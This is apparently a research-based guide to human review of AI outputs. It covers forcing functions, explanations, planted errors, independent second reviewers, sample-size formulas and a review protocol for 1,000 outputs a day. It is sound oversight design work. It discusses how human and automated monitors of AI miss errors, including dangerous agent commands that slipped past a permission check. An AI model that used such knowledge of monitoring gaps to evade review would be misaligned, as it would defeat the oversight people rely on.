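A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before accepting a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or press a button.

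When the AI was wrong, participants who faced a forced step followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They also found the right ingredient in 27% of these meals, compared with 8%. People who had no AI found it in 49%, so the forced steps removed only part of the harm. The three steps worked about equally well, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than the other two.

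Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed (57% with a forced step and 56% without), so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes the forced steps as reducing reliance on correct predictions. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, the forced steps would lower overall accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

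People who answer first must still decide when to switch to the AI's answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had already answered switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had all participants answer questions before seeing advice from GPT-4o, and tested three ways of presenting that advice. One added a sentence reminding people to verify the information. Another highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high. The third gave the argument but left out the answer, so that people had to work it out. The table covers reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The researchers made the advice wrong half the time.

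| How the advice appeared | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44% | 34% | 0.26 |
| With a reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Without the final answer | 63% | 42% | 0.53 |

The highlighting seems mostly to have moved the threshold. The reminder did better on both rates, which is surprising for such a general warning. But it did not clearly improve results on a second task, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of this balance across the two tasks, and only the reminder's improvement on the LSAT was statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

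Forced steps have done no better in some studies of more realistic work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had 214 people check an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before their final verdict, some had to say what a step in the plan assumed, and others had to say what would happen if its most important step failed. Neither prompt clearly reduced over-acceptance or over-rejection compared with a plain "Proceed" button, and nor did using both. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another experiment, with 373 participants, in which three forced steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

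On this evidence, a forced step makes most sense where a missed error does far more harm than a needless rejection.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations often lower people's threshold for accepting an AI's advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

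Explanations written by language models have mostly had the same effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a prediction were better at telling when to rely on it than people who also saw an explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people judged more answers correct, including wrong ones, after reading either the model's reasoning or a justification it wrote afterwards.

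*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exception, again on LSAT questions. With a language model's explanation, people agreed with 89.2% of correct predictions, up from 62.5%. They also replaced 47.5% of wrong predictions with the right answer, up from 27.5%, though this still left more than half uncorrected. The explanations must have helped people tell good predictions from bad, because greater trust alone could not have produced both changes.

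The effort of checking may explain the difference. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced over-acceptance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A reader can check an argument about an LSAT question using only the question itself, but an explanation of a medical prediction may rest on facts the reader cannot see.

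A team should therefore add an explanation only if it makes the output easier to check, as quotations from sources did for inexperienced fact-checkers at Google DeepMind. Even then, easy checks can draw attention away from difficult ones. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people checking a web agent's answers often verified the arithmetic, or compared a screenshot with the text, and missed an error elsewhere.

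### Practice, accountability and planted errors

People seem to check a system more thoroughly when they have seen it fail during training than when they have only been told it can fail. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people in a process-control simulation. Those who encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. More checking does not guarantee better judgment, and the experiment does not show whether such training also makes people reject more correct advice. To help reviewers tell correct outputs from wrong ones, the practice set probably needs correct outputs that look suspicious as well as wrong ones that look fine.

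Accountability can also make people more careful. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Reviewers should therefore have to answer for rejecting correct outputs as well as for missing errors.

Reviewers who have a "cannot tell" button may stop using it once they see the AI's verdict. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice made people 30 percentage points less likely to withhold judgment. Raising the stakes is not enough by itself, since higher stakes did not clearly reduce that effect. The advice also lowered accuracy by 17 points when stakes were low and by 11 when they were high.

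Airport security uses planted errors to test and train people while they work. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then tells screeners whether they found the weapon. Experiments on searching for rare objects suggest how such feedback helps. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tested several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Short bursts of practice with many targets and feedback after each picture worked. People then kept a lower threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

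This remedy moves the threshold, so false alarms should also rise. But it avoids the problem with item-by-item feedback when errors are rare, because half the feedback is about errors when half the practice items are wrong.

### A protocol for 1,000 outputs a day

Suppose a team is responsible for 1,000 AI outputs a day. Twenty are wrong, and 100 could do serious or irreversible harm. An automated check flags half of all errors and 5% of correct outputs, and a person needs four minutes to review each output. These figures are invented, and a real team would use its own.

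| Decision | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which items people see | The 100 high-harm outputs, about 53 others that the automated check flags, and 47 chosen at random from the rest | Inferred: researchers have tested routing, but not this mix |
| Items per session | 15, with a change of task afterwards | Untested |
| What reviewers see first | The request and source material, before any verdict on the output | Tested, with mixed results |
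| What they see next | Evidence that makes checking easier, then the automated check's finding | Inferred from tests of explanations and fact-checking |
| Second reviewer | Judges without seeing the first reviewer's decision | Inferred from combinations of separate judgments |
| Practice | Four items a day for each reviewer, two of them wrong, with immediate answers | Inferred from search experiments |
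| Planted items | Five wrong and five verified correct outputs a day across the team | Measurement by calculation; effect on reviewers of AI untested |
| After a serious visible error | Full review of the affected kind of output until a fixed number pass | Untested |

The 900 outputs outside the high-harm group contain 18 errors. The automated check flags 9 of them, along with about 44 correct outputs. People therefore review 200 real outputs containing 11 or 12 errors, which raises the base rate from 2% to nearly 6%. The other 800 outputs, with 8 or 9 errors, go out unread. Reading everything would take 67 hours a day, and reviewers would come across errors less often.

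The random sample lets the team estimate how many errors the automated check misses. Over 20 working days it covers 940 outputs, of which about 10 will be wrong. Reviewers who catch half of the errors will find about 5, so the team has to double the count to estimate the true number.

Seven reviewers can handle the 210 real and planted items in two one-hour sessions each. The limit of 15 items per session is a cautious guess, well below the 50 requests after which testers in Anthropic's permission study did worst, but that study did not establish a safe session length.

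Judging first works differently for different outputs. If the AI has classified something, such as a scan or an insurance claim, the reviewer can make the same judgment before seeing the AI's. If it has written a letter or a program, the reviewer has to read the output to judge it, but can first use the request to list what a correct output must do, including in edge cases. For code that calculates what members owe, the list might include handling a refund as large as the charge.

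The reviewer reads the output and records "accept", "reject" or "cannot tell" before seeing what the automated check found. They can change their decision afterwards, but the software keeps both versions. The team can then see whether the check's findings lead reviewers to correct their mistakes or to abandon sound decisions.

### Keeping the second reviewer independent

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining people with an AI, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The researchers simulated the alternative by combining judgments that people had already made without AI advice.

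Breaking ties this way was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than the usual arrangement, and it needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It was 10.4 points more accurate where the AI was right but 11.9 points less accurate where the AI was wrong. With 50 errors among 1,000 outputs, it would avoid about 99 needless rejections but let through about 6 more errors. It would therefore be the worse choice if a missed error did more than about 17 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

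The protocol lets the second reviewer settle disagreements about ordinary outputs only. If two reviewers disagree about a high-harm output, the team holds it until a named person with the authority to stop it has read both reviewers' notes.

The second reviewer gets every output that the first reviewer rejected or could not judge. The software should also mix in some outputs that the first reviewer accepted, and hide the first decision, so that the second reviewer doesn't know which ones a colleague doubted. If first reviewers catch half of the errors and reject 15% of correct outputs, they will send about 37 outputs a day to the second reviewer, and the team could add 20 accepted ones.

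The strongest reviewers should break ties. In the study by Berger and colleagues, having a high performer break ties raised accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points over ordinary AI advice, depending on the first person's skill. Having a low performer break them lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points compared with AI advice.

Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second does not protect against errors that both would overlook. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* notes the same limit for eye screening. A second reviewer who works from the original documents, instead of the summary the first reviewer used, has a better chance of noticing something new.

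### How many errors to plant

Measuring the catch rate takes a long time because ordinary errors are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 outputs with 20 defects. A representative sample of 100 contains only 2 defects, so missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

The number of planted errors a team needs depends on the margin of error it can accept:

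number of planted errors = (1.96 ÷ margin of error)² × catch rate × (1 − catch rate)

Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about (1.96 ÷ 0.10)² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 96 planted errors, where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Five planted errors a day produce 100 in 20 working days, which is enough for a monthly estimate. Halving the margin to 5 points would take about 384.

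The calculation assumes that the planted errors are independent tests. If most of them are of one type that everybody overlooks, the true margin of error is wider. The estimate also describes the team as a whole. Each of the seven reviewers would see about 14 planted errors a month, so an estimate for one reviewer would have a margin of 26 percentage points either way.

The verified correct outputs measure the other failure, which is rejecting outputs that are right. If reviewers reject 15% of them, a sample of 100 is enough to estimate the false rejection rate to within about 7 percentage points. Some of these outputs should look odd at first, because reviewers will rarely object to ones that are obviously fine.

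Planting errors makes them seem more common than they are. If the team added all 96 planted errors to one day's 1,000 outputs, the apparent error rate would jump from 2% to 10.6%. Under the protocol, errors rise from just under 6% to just under 8% of the items people review. Even that increase may make reviewers slightly more likely to object, so the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues.

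Planted errors should come from real mistakes the current system has made, including omissions. The team needs to replace them when the system changes or reviewers begin to recognise them. The software must remove every planted error before release, whether or not a reviewer catches it.

### After a serious visible error

A serious error may lead a team to abandon a tool that is still better than the alternative, as many forecasters did in the 2015 experiments. If the team keeps the tool, a few good days may be enough to bring back routine approval. It can guard against both by agreeing on a rule in advance:

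1. On the day of the error, people start reviewing every output of the affected kind before release. The rules for other outputs stay the same unless the cause, such as a faulty update, could affect them too. If the cause is unknown and the possible harm is grave, the team pauses the whole system until it can rule that out.
2. The team searches earlier outputs for the same mistake and adds examples to the practice and planted sets.
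3. Full review ends only after a fixed number of outputs in a row have passed without another serious error. A new one restarts the count.
4. The team withdraws the tool only if the replacement would do less harm on the same work, counting both wrong outputs and correct work lost or delayed.

The number in the third step depends on how well reviewers catch errors:

outputs needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − highest acceptable error rate × catch rate)

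Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of these outputs contain a serious error. If reviewers caught everything, 149 clean outputs in a row would be enough. If they catch only half of the errors, the team needs 299.

If people decided for themselves when to relax, they would end the full review much sooner. The students in the spacecraft experiment trusted the aid fully again after about 20 correct diagnoses, and some of the programmers looking for silent errors seemed to relax after a single correct program. The rule doesn't depend on anyone's trust, but applying it requires knowing the catch rate, which is another reason to plant errors.

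After the required number of clean outputs, the team can return to normal sampling in stages. Jarmak recommends widening a coding agent's authority one step at a time within each type of action, without treating good results on one type as evidence about another. For example, a month of safe file edits would not show that the agent can safely delete a database.

### Costs and objections

The protocol takes about 20 hours of work a day: 14 for first reviews, nearly 4 for second reviews and nearly 2 for practice. That is less than a third of the time needed to read all 1,000 outputs once. The 20 hours do not include preparing the planted items, which may take an expert longer than reviewing them.

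Reviewers may object to the interruptions. In interviews for the experiment on AI plans, one participant said that imagining a failed step "interrupted my thought process", and another found it more work than expected. Six of the 12 people interviewed preferred the question about the plan's assumptions because it gave them a place to start. In the meal experiment, people found the AI more complex to use when they faced a forced step.

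Jarmak warns that a team that judges such steps by user satisfaction will keep the least disruptive ones, which may also be the least useful. Jarmak suggests putting them only at the point of acceptance, where careless approval is both likely and harmful, and asking for a specific piece of evidence instead of a ticked box. Jarmak also recommends an emergency bypass that records who used it, why, and what has to happen afterwards. These are mostly untested design proposals.

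Planted errors can feel like traps, so managers should tell reviewers that some items are planted, explain why, and show them the results of each batch. They should not punish anyone for a single miss, and 14 planted errors a month are too few for ranking people. Letting reviewers correct an output, instead of only approving or rejecting it, may also make the system easier to accept, as letting people adjust forecasts did.

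Some of the measures help some people more than others. In the meal experiment, the forced steps improved performance on the whole task more for people who enjoy effortful thinking than for people who don't, although both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient. A team should check for such differences before deciding that a measure works for everyone.

### When an automated check should take over

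Software should enforce any rule it can check exactly, such as a ban on an agent writing outside its allowed folder. For reviews that need judgment, the team can test people and an automated check on the same planted errors and verified correct outputs. If the automated check catches more errors than people do and rejects fewer correct outputs, it should do the routine review. If it does better on only one of these measures, the choice depends on how much harm missed errors and wrongly rejected outputs each cause.

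Keeping a human reviewer alongside the check is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches errors that the check misses. Suppose the check leaves 10 errors among 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer who reads all of them catches 1 error and rejects 30 correct outputs. Even ignoring the reviewer's time, the review does more good than harm only if missing an error is more than 30 times as harmful as rejecting a correct output. In Anthropic's permission study, people caught very few of the dangerous commands that the check had missed.

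People should still handle the cases where they have information the check lacks, such as what a user meant by an instruction or what a caller has just reported about a child. They should also keep reading the 47 random outputs a day, because they may catch new kinds of error that the check misses.
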